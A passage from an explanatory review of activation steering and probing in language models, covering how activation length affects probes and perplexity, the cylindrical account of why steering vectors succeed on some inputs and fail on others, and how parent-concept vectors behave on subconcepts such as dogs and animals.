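The tests covered truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes did as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were near chance. But length did affect text quality. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the concept's effect.

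This corrects the method but keeps linearity, since each concept still has one fixed direction. It is also compatible with treating an activation as a sum of concept vectors, because scaling the activation multiplies every term by the same number and leaves the relative strengths of the concepts unchanged. But the results are averages over datasets, so they don't show whether controlling the angle works on the particular inputs where a vector fails. Activation lengths also vary little in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, so differences in length can explain only a small part of the problem there.

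### Sensitive and insensitive sectors

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute unreliable steering to overlap between concept vectors. They take the ideal steering direction for an input to be the direction from its activation to the activation for a version that expresses the concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs also moves the activation perpendicular to this direction, which can help or hurt steering.

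They picture the ideal path as the axis of a cylinder. In some sectors around the axis, the sideways push contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined, and the concept appears at a low steering strength. In other sectors, other concepts dominate and delay or suppress it. The sectors differ from input to input, so the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on another.

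Gao and colleagues prove that the axis and the steering vector don't reveal where the sensitive sectors are. A small example shows the reason. In two dimensions, let three concepts have the directions

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A difference of (1, 0) could mean that A has increased by 1, or that B and C have each decreased by 1 and A hasn't changed, because −B − C is also (1, 0). When there are more concepts than dimensions, many combinations of concepts produce the same difference.

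In tests of this account on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B, removing the sideways part of the steering vector kept the text coherent at higher strengths, but the concept also needed more strength to appear. This fix is impractical because it requires knowing the ideal path for each input in advance. Among pairs of inputs for the same concept, those with similar ideal paths did not need similar steering strengths (correlation of −0.03).

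Their account predicts the lack of correlation, but anything else that makes steering erratic, such as non-linear processing in later layers, could also cause it. The proof covers only predictions from two vectors, so it might still be possible to predict from the full activation which inputs will respond to steering.

Gao and colleagues keep the assumption that concepts have fixed directions and add up. They reject the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular, which researchers had already abandoned in the theory of superposition. If they are right, a better estimate of the average vector won't make steering reliable on every input, even if the model is perfectly additive.

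### Using a parent's vector for a subconcept

If the vector for dog contains the vector for animal, the animal vector should detect texts about dogs. But it should give texts about cats the same score, so it can't distinguish dogs from cats. A trained probe for "animal" may do worse, because it can fit its training data by detecting something that merely correlates with animals. If all the animals in the training texts are mammals, the probe might learn to detect fur and then miss fish. Testing the probe on kinds of animal that were not in the training texts would reveal this.

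The contrast set also affects how well a parent's vector works as a detector. When Gangloff used generic mathematical texts as the contrast set in the smaller model, texts about a subconcept scored 0.96 times as high on the parent's vector as the parent's own texts did, but the ratio for unrelated concepts was also high, at 0.86. Subtracting the average over all concepts, as in his main experiments, lowered the ratio to 0.76 for parents and to about 0 for unrelated concepts.

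The animal vector is suited to steering a text towards animals in general. Adding it to a text about dogs could make the dog less specific. Suppose the activation is the sum of an animal part and a dog-specific part, which are perpendicular and both of length 1. After normalisation, the dog-specific part has length 0.71. Adding another unit of the animal vector before normalisation reduces this to 0.45.

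The effect on real texts may not be specific to the parent either. When Gangloff added a parent's vector to texts about its subconcept, the parent's readout typically ranked only 17th to 48th among the 136 concepts he measured.

Subtracting the animal vector is an equally poor way to remove dogs from a text, because it leaves the dog-specific part in place. It is better to subtract a vector built by contrasting dog texts with texts about other animals. To turn a dog into a cat, a researcher can add the cat vector minus the dog vector, which cancels the animal part they share.
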